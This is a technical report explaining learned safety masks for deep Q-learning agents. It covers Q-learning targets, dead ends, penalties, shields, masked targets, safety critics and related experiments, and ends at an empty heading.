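# Learned safety masks for deep Q-learning agents

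## Deep Q-learning, unsafe states and action masks

A learned safety mask is a model that predicts from data which actions will lead a reinforcement learning agent into harm, and removes those actions before the agent chooses. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward from its surroundings (the environment), and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In deep Q-learning, a family of such methods, a neural network scores each available action and the agent takes the one with the highest score. A mask is meant to keep the agent away from dangerous actions it has not yet tried, which deep Q-learning does not do by itself. Designers can train the mask before the agent (two-stage training) or update both during the same run (joint training).

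### What the Q-values measure

At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r and lands in a next state s'. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward two steps away counts γ² times its face value. The sum of these discounted rewards is the return. Q(s,a) is the highest expected return the agent can get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

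Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q(s',a') ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state.

A small example with γ = 0.9 makes this concrete. The agent starts in A and can reach two other places, P and B.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q(s,a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | detour | 12 | safe end | 12 |
| A | bridge | 0 | P | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| A | ice | 2 | B | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |
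| P | cross | 10 | safe end | 10 |
| P | jump | 20 | fall | 20 |
| B | left | 0 | fall | 0 |
| B | right | 0 | fall | 0 |

An agent with accurate Q-values takes the bridge and jumps, because 18 exceeds 12. If it planned to cross instead, the bridge would be worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it would take the detour. The agent has learned correctly, since jumping is the best policy for these rewards, but the rewards leave out the one thing the designer cares about. Real reward functions can have the same defect. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot barber that earns reward for a closer shave, where going slightly closer than the best shave is catastrophic.

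### How a deep Q-network learns them

With seven state-action pairs a table is enough. With images as states it isn't, and a network has to estimate Q instead. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven Atari games from raw pixels. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated Q. In the Atari runs ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed at 0.1 for the other nine million.
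2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s') in a replay buffer. The Atari buffer held the most recent million frames and overwrote the oldest.
3. It draws a random batch of 32 stored transitions. Consecutive frames look alike, and random draws break up that correlation.
4. For each transition it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s',a'). If the episode ended at s', the target is just r.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y.

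The target in step 4 depends on the network's own estimates, so it changes whenever the weights do. Mnih and colleagues computed it with weights from an earlier iteration. Later versions of DQN keep a separate copy of the network, called the target network, and update it only occasionally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents this as a way to make the target change more slowly.

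Suppose every estimate in the example starts at zero. The first time the agent takes the bridge, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the bridge's estimated value stays at zero. Later the agent jumps while acting at random, and repeated updates push Q(P, jump) towards 20. Once the target network reflects this new value, replaying the old bridge transition from the buffer gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Experiencing the fall therefore raises the estimated value of taking the bridge.

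### Unsafe states and dead ends

An unsafe state is one the designer wants the agent never to visit, such as a collision or a fall. A violation is one visit to an unsafe state. Violations during training and after deployment need separate counts, because an agent can have none in one phase and many in the other.

B is not itself unsafe, but both actions there end in a fall. A state like this, from which every course of action reaches an unsafe state, is called a dead end. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep acting in a dead end for some time before the bad outcome occurs. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, applied the idea to intensive care, where a dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment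 follows. Their formal definition requires the negative outcome to occur with probability one.

Dead ends matter for masks because the last avoidable mistake can come well before the harm. In the example, that mistake is choosing ice at A. A mask that blocked only actions whose next state was unsafe would allow it. P, by contrast, is not a dead end, since the agent can still cross.

(Names vary in the literature. The "danger states" of Lipton and colleagues are those within a small number of steps of a catastrophe, whether or not the agent can still escape.)

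### Why a penalty comes too late

Random exploration will eventually try every available action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that an agent that learns without a model of its environment and has no prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the next state is unsafe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of this form as baselines, with λ = 1 and λ = 1000. In the bridge example, with λ = 1 the jump is worth 19 and the bridge 17.1, so the agent still prefers the bridge to the detour. With λ = 8 the agent takes the detour, but in P it would still jump, because the jump is worth 12 and the alternative 10. With λ = 1000 the jump is worth −980, and no agent with accurate values would choose it. But the agent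 learns accurate values from transitions in its buffer, and the −980 enters the buffer only when the agent falls.

Even perfect values don't prevent violations while the agent keeps exploring. With λ = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the exploration rate at which the Atari agents spent most of their training, 1 in 30 episodes starts with a random step onto the ice, which always ends in a fall. Another 1 in 30 starts with a random step onto the bridge, and 1 in 20 of those ends in a random jump. Altogether, the fully trained agent falls in 3.5% of episodes. Switching exploration off at deployment would remove these falls if the values stay accurate.

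Deep Q-learning agents may keep returning to catastrophic states even after learning to avoid them. Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving uphill, and it kept dying periodically. On Cart-Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues attribute these failures to forgetting. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, fewer of them remain in the replay buffer, and once the last ones drop out, the updates no longer discourage the agent from returning to them. Sampling the catastrophic states more often did not improve on the plain DQN.

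Saunders and colleagues saw something similar in Atari games. They declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A human blocked all catastrophes at first, after which the agent played unblocked but received a large penalty for each one. Its catastrophe rate did not appear to converge to zero in any of the three games. The Pong agent used A3C, a method that trains a policy directly, so the problem isn't limited to Q-learning. The Space Invaders agent was a DQN, but it was a less fair test of penalties because the implementation clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh the points available in the rest of a game.

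These are old experiments on small networks, and they don't prove that every penalised agent forgets, but later work makes the same basic complaint about penalties. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) says that penalties give no guarantee even when the agent only exploits what it knows. Raising the penalty also has a drawback. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) points out that heavy penalties early in training can trap an agent in a poor local optimum and deter it from risky regions with high reward. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) therefore aims for the agent never to visit an unsafe state during learning, which is stricter than aiming for a low rate of violations.

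### Action masks and where they come from

An action mask is a function m(s,a) that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. The agent chooses only among the allowed actions. In the example, a correct mask sets m(A, ice) = 0 and m(P, jump) = 0 before the agent has ever fallen. The mask can also limit the maximum over a' in the learning target to allowed actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as a way to guide exploration by excluding actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe. Masks did not begin as a safety device, and many only remove illegal moves in a game.

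The simplest way to build a mask is to have a person write down rules. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) builds masks this way. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews several such masks for driving, including one that uses traffic rules to restrict a DQN variant's lane changes. Rules are easy to write and read, but they cover only what their author thought of, and Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coding does not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse.

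A designer who has a model of the environment can compute the mask instead, which is then usually called a shield. Könighofer and colleagues describe the computation for the worst case. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent outside the set. In the example, the algorithm starts with the fall and adds B, since left and right both lead to the fall. It leaves out P because the agent can choose cross there, and A because the agent can choose detour. The shield blocks jump and ice, which is the correct mask.

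When outcomes are partly random, requiring zero risk may leave the agent with no allowed actions. A probabilistic shield therefore computes each action's risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The proof that comes with the shield applies only to the model of the environment, so the shield won't protect against an unsafe state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. Current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

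A mask can also be learned from data, which requires neither a complete set of rules nor a model of the environment. Saunders and colleagues built an early example, the "Blocker", an image classifier trained on four and a half hours of a human's decisions to block or allow an Atari agent's actions. The Blocker replaced a bad action after the agent had proposed it, rather than masking it beforehand, but it learned the same function m(s,a). Many later methods use a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance that an action will later lead to an unsafe state.

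A learned mask lacks the shield's proof of safety. It also raises the question of how to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, which *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats as central to safe exploration. The Blocker learned from a human who could already recognise such actions. Without such a teacher, the examples of harm have to come from a simulator, old records or the agent's own violations.

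### An agent that earns reward and keeps falling

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares agents with and without masks in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with hazards. The agents used PPO, which trains a policy directly and has no Q-learning target, and their masks were shields computed from an exact model. The results are therefore evidence about masking in general, but only weak evidence about learned masks or DQNs.

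In the first environment, the agent had to reach a goal past lava, over slippery tiles that displaced it with probability 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and agents with no shield, and averaged five runs of each. The unshielded agent converged to a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training, despite the penalty. The shielded agents reached high reward early, with few violations.

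A threshold above zero allows some risk at every step, and the risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step problem in which one action carries a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the total risk is not supposed to exceed 10%. The shield allows the action at every step because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster.

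The second MiniGridSafe environment replaced the lava with a patrolling adversary, and the shield used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent kept being captured and its reward stayed low.

Unmasked agents sometimes learn to be safe. In a drone-delivery task that Könighofer and colleagues ran, also with PPO, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid a hostile second drone and earned about the same reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions that the shielded agent never had. In their other task, wind could push the drone into a building, and the unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 kept the agent slightly further from the walls and raised its reward above the unshielded agent's. With a threshold of 0, the agent went all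 the way round the building, and its final reward was lower.

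## How a mask changes action choice and the Q-learning update

A DQN agent has to apply its mask both when it chooses an action and when it computes the learning target, whether a person wrote the mask, an algorithm computed it or a model learned it. Blocking actions during selection keeps the agent safe if the mask is right. But the learning target uses the maximum value over next actions, and if the agent ignores the mask there, it can act safely but still perform poorly.

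### Choosing among the allowed actions

Write A(s) for the set of actions the mask allows in state s. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict both of DQN's ways of choosing to this set. The greedy choice becomes

a = argmax Q(s,a) over a in A(s),

and the exploratory choice becomes a uniform random draw from A(s).

Programmers often implement the greedy choice by setting the Q-value of every blocked action to minus infinity just before the comparison. The network still computes a value for every action, and the mask only changes which values the agent compares. Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025), in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, do this for a DQN that assigns tasks to workstations. Their mask removes infeasible actions, such as reassigning a completed task, rather than unsafe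 ones.

The mask needs to apply to both greedy and random action choices. In the bridge example, all of the heavily penalised agent's falls came from random steps, so masking only its greedy choice would still leave it falling in 3.5% of episodes. With the random draw masked too, the agent can pick only detour or bridge at A and only cross at P, so it never falls.

### Why the target needs the mask too

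The ordinary Q-learning target takes its maximum over all actions in the next state. A masked target takes it only over the allowed ones:

y = r + γ max Q(s',a') over a' in A(s').

Suppose the buffer still holds some jumps recorded before the designer added the mask, so the network correctly estimates the jump's value as 20.

| | Unmasked target | Masked target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest value the target uses at P | 20 (jump) | 10 (cross) |
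| Q(A, bridge) | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Q(A, detour) | 12 | 12 |
| Greedy choice at A | bridge | detour |
| Return the agent earns | 9 | 12 |

With the unmasked target, the agent walks onto the bridge because the target counts the value of a jump that the mask will block. It then has to cross instead, which gives a return of 9, while the detour would have given 12. No violation occurs, so a safety log would not reveal the mistake. More experience doesn't correct it either. Each crossing confirms that Q(P, cross) is 10, but the target for the bridge still uses the jump's value of 20.

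The agent need not ever have jumped for this to go wrong. If it has only trained under the mask, nothing in the buffer determines Q(P, jump), and the network's output there is an extrapolation from other states and actions. Any value above 12/0.9, about 13.3, is enough to draw the agent onto the bridge. An unmasked agent with an inflated estimate would sooner or later try the jump and find out what it was worth. The masked agent can't. (In a table whose entries all start at zero, this example would come out right by luck, since 0 is less than 10.)

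Krasowski and colleagues include the maximum over allowed actions in their masked DQN, and Kalweit and colleagues (2020) built their Deep Constrained Q-learning algorithm around it. In Double DQN, a common variant where one network selects a' and another evaluates it, the mask has to apply to the selection of a'.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses the same Q-learning update for a simulated vehicle cruising at 2,500 metres per second and an altitude of 35 kilometres. The agent chooses among 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. A mask computed from a model of the vehicle excludes any combination that would break a hard limit on heating, load, dynamic pressure or Mach number, or lead to a state from which the agent could no longer stay within those limits. Rastgoftar calls the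 update "mask-consistent" because the same mask applies to the target and to the agent's choices. Its stated purpose is to stop over-optimistic values from spreading through actions the agent cannot take.

To avoid abrupt commands, the flight agent also limits its choice to the allowed actions closest to its previous one. The target leaves out this smoothness rule and takes the maximum over the whole allowed set, because Rastgoftar wants the values to reflect every feasible decision. By the reasoning in the bridge example, though, this leaves a milder version of the same mismatch, since the target can use the value of an action too far from the current command for the agent to choose next.

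Rastgoftar presents one simulated flight, in which the vehicle starts with its flight-path angle out of range, recovers, and then stays inside the desired envelope without breaking a hard limit. The study doesn't compare this flight with a run that uses an unmasked target, and it stores its values in a table rather than a neural network. The argument above therefore supports the masked target more than this experiment does.

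### What the replay buffer has to hold

With a mask, the target also depends on A(s'), so a stored transition (s, a, r, s') is no longer enough to compute it. The agent can store the set A(s') with the transition or recompute it each time it draws the transition from the buffer. The full loop follows.

```
allowed(s):
    return all actions a with m(s,a) = 1
    if there are none, return only fallback(s)

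at each step:
    with probability ε:  a = random choice from allowed(s)
    otherwise:           a = argmax of Q(s,a) over allowed(s)
    take a, observe r and s'
    store (s, a, r, s', allowed(s'))

    draw a batch, and for each stored transition:
        if the episode ended at s':  y = r
        otherwise:  y = r + γ · max of Q_target(s',a') over allowed(s')
        adjust the weights to shrink (Q(s,a) − y)²
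```

Storing the set of allowed actions takes one bit per action. Recomputing it can take a lot of computation when each check involves a model of the environment because, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, the work grows in proportion to the number of actions. With 20 actions and batches of 32, every update would need 640 checks. A learned mask usually takes less computation, because one pass through a network can score all the actions in a state. Recomputing is also safer if the mask changes during training, since a stored set may contain errors from an older version of the mask that have since been corrected.

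Transitions collected before the mask was added can stay in the buffer. A jump recorded at P still trains Q(P, jump) towards 20, but neither the agent's choice nor the masked target uses that value. This training can affect other estimates only through shared weights.

### Replacing, penalising or pushing down blocked actions

With masking, the agent never proposes blocked actions, and the network receives no training signal about them. A designer can instead let the agent propose any action and change blocked ones before they take effect. Replacement swaps a blocked action for an allowed one, chosen either at random or by a failsafe controller, a separate controller built to keep the system safe. Projection swaps it for the closest allowed action. This requires a measure of distance between actions, and a set like detour, bridge and ice may not have a sensible one.

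When the executed action can differ from the proposed one, the designer has to decide which to store in the buffer. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose the agent at P proposes to jump, the system makes it cross instead, and any penalty for a blocked proposal is 5. Suppose also that Q(P, jump) starts at 20 and Q(P, cross) is already correct at 10.

| Option | What the buffer receives | Q(P, jump) becomes | Unmasked target for the bridge |
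| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | jump, reward 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Adaption penalty | jump, reward 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Safe action | cross, reward 10 | stays at 20 | 18 |
| Both | cross, reward 10, and jump, reward 5 | 5 | 9 |

With naive storage, replacement needs no masked target. The agent learns that proposing a jump at P results in a crossing, which is true as long as the system keeps intervening. Krasowski and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros and colleagues that reached the same conclusion for Q-learning with projection. But jump and cross now have the same value, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing jumps. If the buffer receives only the executed action, the bridge problem returns, because no update lowers Q(P, jump).

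Penalising the agent for proposing an unsafe action breaks the tie. Unlike an ordinary penalty, which enters the replay buffer only when the agent falls, this one also enters it while the agent is crossing safely. Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor and found that, on average, penalising proposals gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both action replacement and action projection.

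Ali and colleagues trained a PPO agent with a negative reward for infeasible assignments instead of a mask, and it did not converge to the best schedule. The masked version found an optimal schedule within 400 episodes.

Some systems refuse the action and leave the agent where it was. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) explain in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* why a plain DQN learns slowly from refusals. A refused jump earns no reward and leaves the agent at P, so its target is γ max Q(P,a'), which is γ times the value of the best action there. If crossing is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the refused jump's value settles at 9. Deep Q-learning usually sets γ between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.99 the value settles at 9.9, so the network has to distinguish two values that differ by 1%.

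Getting that far can also take a long time. If Q(P, jump) starts at 20, each full round of updates multiplies it by γ. The value drops below 10 after 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. Until then, the greedy agent at P keeps proposing the jump.

Seurin and colleagues' remedy is an extra term in the loss. They adapted it from imitation learning, where a similar term pushes the value of an expert's action above the values of the others. For a refused action b in state s, the term is

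Q(s,b) − min [ Q(s,a) − δ ],

where the minimum runs over the valid actions a, and δ is a margin. It is positive unless the refused action's value lies at least δ below that of the worst valid action, and training pushes the value down until it does. In their experiments, where rewards lay between 0 and 1, δ was 0.1, and the extra term had half the weight of the usual DQN loss. Once every refused action in a state ranks below every valid one, the ordinary maximum passes over them all. The loss then has the same effect as a masked target.

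Computing the minimum requires knowing which actions are valid. The agent seldom visits the same state twice, so Seurin and colleagues trained a second network to predict validity from which past actions were accepted or refused. This network resembles a learned mask, but it never removes an action. The researchers argue that removing a valid action by mistake can irreversibly damage the policy, whereas their loss only shifts the action values slightly. The second network predicted poorly early in training, but this did not hurt the agent.

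They tested the method on two small problems. In a maze with rooms of five colours, the agent had 15 actions, only three of which worked in any given room. A plain DQN reached the exit about 20% of the time and kept repeating forbidden actions. The plain DQN also solved a text adventure with 46 possible commands about half the time. With the extra loss, the agent proposed fewer forbidden actions in both tasks and converged faster to near-optimal policies.

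These 2019 experiments compare the loss with an unmasked DQN, so they don't show whether it beats masking. The refused actions also only wasted time. If an agent can really fall, a low Q-value can't replace a block, because random exploration can still choose the dangerous action. The loss is also only appropriate if a refusal is never the best outcome. If every valid action loses reward, staying put may be best, and the loss would then push the Q-values away from their true values.

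### When the mask blocks every action

A correct mask always leaves the agent something to do, provided the agent starts in a safe place. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by induction: an action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to has a safe action of its own, so the agent never runs out. Rastgoftar obtains the same property by repeatedly deleting states that have no acceptable action. In the states that remain, the mask leaves between 1 and 20 of the 20 actions. (The flight model divides the continuous range of states into roughly 10,000 cells and tests each action from one representative point per cell, so the check doesn't strictly cover the rest of the cell.)

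A learned mask, however, can let an unsafe action through (a false allow), and the agent may then reach B, where both left and right are blocked. It can also remove a safe action (a false block), which may leave the agent with no actions in a harmless state.

If the mask forbids every action, the greedy choice is undefined. When the program masks actions by setting their values to minus infinity, all the actions tie, and the agent takes whichever one the tie-breaking rule returns, often the first in the list. The effect on learning can be worse, because the maximum in the target also becomes minus infinity, and a single such target can corrupt the network's weights.

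So the designer has to specify a fallback action for when the mask blocks every action. If a failsafe controller exists, it is a natural candidate. Krasowski and colleagues describe continuing with the last plan that passed the safety check when a projection method finds no acceptable action. If the mask comes from a risk estimate, the agent can take the action with the lowest estimated risk. Ali and colleagues replace an infeasible assignment with a null action, which suits a factory where waiting is usually harmless, but a quadrotor that does nothing may crash.

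The fallback also has to fit the learning update. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues used a failsafe controller that could issue commands outside the DQN's discrete actions. The network had no output to train for such a command, so they left out the two storage options that record the executed action. The target also needs a value for the state where every action is blocked. The pseudocode above uses the Q-value of the fallback, which works if the fallback is one of the network's actions. Ending the episode there is simpler, but it gives the state a value of zero. If all rewards in the task are negative, zero is higher than any other return the agent could get, so it would learn to seek out states where the mask blocks every action.

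### Masking, replacement and projection on the same DQN

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor near a set point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They computed one set of safe states for each task from a model and used it for all three approaches. They trained each version ten times and measured deployment over 30 episodes.

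On the pendulum, every DQN version ended with a mean reward between −0.07 and −0.09, where closer to zero is better. On the quadrotor, the masked DQN averaged −0.15, while the versions with replacement and projection averaged between about −0.05 and −0.09. None of them had any violations on either task.

The quadrotor result is only weak evidence against masking, because the masked DQN's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.16, about twice the reward gap. Krasowski and colleagues do note that random replacement has a general advantage, because every blocked proposal leads to extra exploration among the safe actions. Replacement also did best on average across their five learning algorithms, but that average is a poor guide to DQNs because it includes a form of masking for continuous actions that works only when the allowed actions form a box around the centre of the range. They judge masking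 particularly easy to implement for discrete actions and say it performs well there.

All of these masks came from a verified model, so the comparison covers only masks that never allow an unsafe action. It doesn't show which method works best when a mask sometimes allows one.

### Whether masking costs reward

A masked agent earns less reward than an agent that is free to do harm, because the mask removes some of its options. In the bridge example, the best plan overall is worth 18 and the best safe plan is worth 12. The more useful comparison is with the best policy that never causes a violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, once learning has converged, an agent with a perfect safety filter earns as much reward as that policy.

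Their filter is a function φ(s,a) that takes the agent's proposed action a in state s and returns the action to execute. Let Ω be the largest set of safe states in which the agent can be certain of staying forever if it takes the right actions, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the agent in Ω. The filter is perfect if, in every state in Ω, it always returns a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. In this report's terms, a perfect filter makes no false allows and no false blocks.

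The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. Under those assumptions, and some technical ones, Oh and colleagues prove three things:

- The agent stays in Ω throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses and however bad its policy is along the way.
- An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold.
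- If a policy comes within some small amount of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then running it through the same filter gives a return within that amount of the best safe policy's.

The last result follows from comparing two Bellman equations. The equation for the filtered problem takes the maximum over all proposed actions, each valued by what happens after the filter has acted, while the equation for the restricted problem takes it over only the safe actions. The two maxima are equal because the filter maps the full set of actions onto exactly the set of safe ones. Since γ is below 1, both equations have the same unique solution.

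At A, for example, the filter might replace ice with detour. Proposing detour, bridge or ice is then worth 12, 9 or 12, so the maximum is 12, the same as when a mask removes ice. The choice of substitute doesn't affect this maximum, because the agent can always propose the best safe action itself. The masked target also estimates the equation restricted to safe actions, so the optimality argument covers both masking and replacement.

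The theorem does not establish that a DQN converges. Its convergence part only carries over existing proofs, such as the one for Q-learning with a table, and no general proof exists for deep Q-networks. The theorem also concerns the end of learning and does not guarantee how long learning takes.

Learned masks also break the conditions on the filter. False blocks reduce the reward the agent can earn. If the mask wrongly removes the detour at A, the best remaining plan is to take the bridge and cross, which is worth 9 rather than 12. The agent never takes the detour under that mask, so it can't discover the error from its own experience.

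False allows make the agent less safe, and how much depends on the reward the wrongly allowed action leads to. Suppose the mask wrongly allows the jump at P. It is still right about six of the seven state-action pairs, but the trained agent now takes the bridge and jumps whenever it acts greedily, because that plan is worth 18. Wrongly allowing ice would do much less damage, because ice is worth only 2 and the trained agent would take it only when exploring. A mask's overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the number of violations, since the agent seeks the highest reward the mask allows and so tends to find the errors that lead to high reward.

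Even without estimation errors, the theorem does not cover a mask with a risk threshold above zero. If every action in every state carries a little risk, Ω is empty and the theorem does not apply. It also does not cover a mask that keeps changing while the agent learns, as happens in joint training.

Oh and colleagues tested an imperfect filter in their own experiments. They trained a simulated car with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, on two tasks. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a surrounding wall in one task, and follow a circle quickly without crossing a wall in the other. They learned a safety policy and an estimate of how safe each state was, and built two filters from them. One used the learned estimate directly. The other simulated 100 steps ahead to check whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and overrode the action if it couldn't.

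The filter that simulated ahead had no violations in five runs of each task. The filter that used the learned estimate had some, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline (plain SAC, and a method that optimises reward under a budget for violations). Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as the baselines' on both tasks, but on the circle task the agent with the learned estimate earned clearly less than the one whose filter simulated ahead. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the learned estimate and kept the ones with the best return and fewest violations, so an untuned filter might have done worse. They give no bound on how much safety or reward an agent can lose when its filter is nearly perfect.

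## What a learned mask predicts

A learned mask has to estimate m(s,a) from a log of past transitions, which doesn't include that label. The log records whether each state was unsafe, but not whether an action had already made a later fall unavoidable. The designer therefore picks a quantity that a network can learn from the log, trains the network to predict it, and converts the prediction into a 0 or 1. If the designer picks the wrong quantity, the mask can allow the agent onto the ice even when the network's predictions are perfect.

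The main choices are these:

| What the network predicts | Training target for (s, a, s') | Usual loss | Decision rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the next state is unsafe | 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise 0 | cross-entropy | block if the probability exceeds the threshold |
| The discounted chance of a later violation | 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise γ × the risk of the next action | squared error | block if the risk exceeds the threshold |
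| Whether the agent can stay safe for ever | 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise the lowest label among the actions at s' | cross-entropy | block if the prediction rounds to 1 |
| The value of reaching a dead end | −1 if the episode ends badly at s', otherwise the highest value among the actions at s' | squared error | limit how often the agent may choose the action, or block it below a threshold |

(Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers. It grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability.)

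### Whether the next state is unsafe

The simplest mask is a classifier that predicts only one step ahead. Each stored transition already contains its label, so the designer doesn't have to assume anything about what the agent does afterwards. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to be Safe* that ordinary supervised learning would be enough if a mask only had to predict the safety of a single step.

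In the bridge example, jump, left and right get the label 1, and everything else gets 0. A perfect classifier blocks jump but allows ice, because ice leads to B, which is not an unsafe state. At B, the classifier blocks both left and right, so the agent has to use its fallback action, but every action at B ends in a fall. Ice is therefore a false allow, even though the classifier predicted every label correctly.

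Widening the label to "a fall follows within two steps" covers the ice, but it also gives the bridge the label 1 in episodes where the agent went on to jump and 0 in episodes where it crossed. The classifier therefore learns the proportion of jumps in the log, which depends more on the agent that produced the log than on the bridge.

### The discounted chance of a later violation

A safety critic passes information about harm backwards from later steps to earlier ones, in the same way that Q-learning passes back reward. Its recursion is

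risk(s,a) = expected value of [ 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise γ × risk(s',a') ],

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The γ here belongs to the critic and need not match the one in the agent's Q-learning update. To train the critic, the designer computes the right-hand side for each stored transition, usually with a target network, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train their critic this way, as do Srinivasan and colleagues.

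With γ = 0.9, left and right at B each score 1, so ice scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 blocks it at A, while the agent can still take the detour. (Both of those papers give the score of 1 to actions taken in an unsafe state rather than to actions that lead into one. That lowers every earlier score by one factor of γ, and ice scores 0.81. A threshold copied from one version to the other is therefore off by one step.)

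The recursion stops at the first violation, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1. A plain discounted sum would also add every later violation, so the score of an agent that stayed in an unsafe state would approach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of methods for autonomous driving, lets episodes continue after a violation but keeps this form of the recursion because the upper bound limits over-estimation.

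If γ = 1 and episodes end at the first violation, the risk is the probability that a violation ever happens, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out. With a smaller γ, the risk also depends on how soon the violation comes. A certain fall on the k-th step, counting the current action as the first, scores γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, an unavoidable fall on the seventh step scores 0.53 and one on the eighth scores 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the first and allows the second. An action with a 48% chance of an immediate fall and no danger afterwards also scores 0.48, so no threshold can separate it from the certain fall on the eighth step.

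The next table gives the most distant certain fall, in steps, that a mask still blocks.

| Critic's γ | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,302 |

A designer who knows the maximum number of steps between entering a dead end and a violation can use it to set the threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume an environment without randomness in which every dead end leads to a violation within H steps. They also assume that the critic's score is exact and reflects the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. Under these assumptions, an action that leads into a dead end has a risk of at least γ^H, and an action that avoids dead ends has a risk of 0. Blocking every action with a risk of γ^H or more therefore blocks all the actions that lead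 into dead ends and no others. In the example, H is 1 and γ^H is 0.9, which is the score of ice.

When dead ends are long, the proof requires a very low threshold. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the threshold has to be about 0.005, and even a small error in the network's output could push an action across it. Raising γ to 0.99 lifts the threshold to 0.61, but it also carries the network's errors back over more steps, and Srinivasan and colleagues use their discount deliberately to limit how far back the failure signal spreads. A low threshold also fails in a random environment where every action carries at least a 1% chance of immediate disaster, because a threshold of 0.005 then blocks every action.

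### Whose future behaviour the risk depends on

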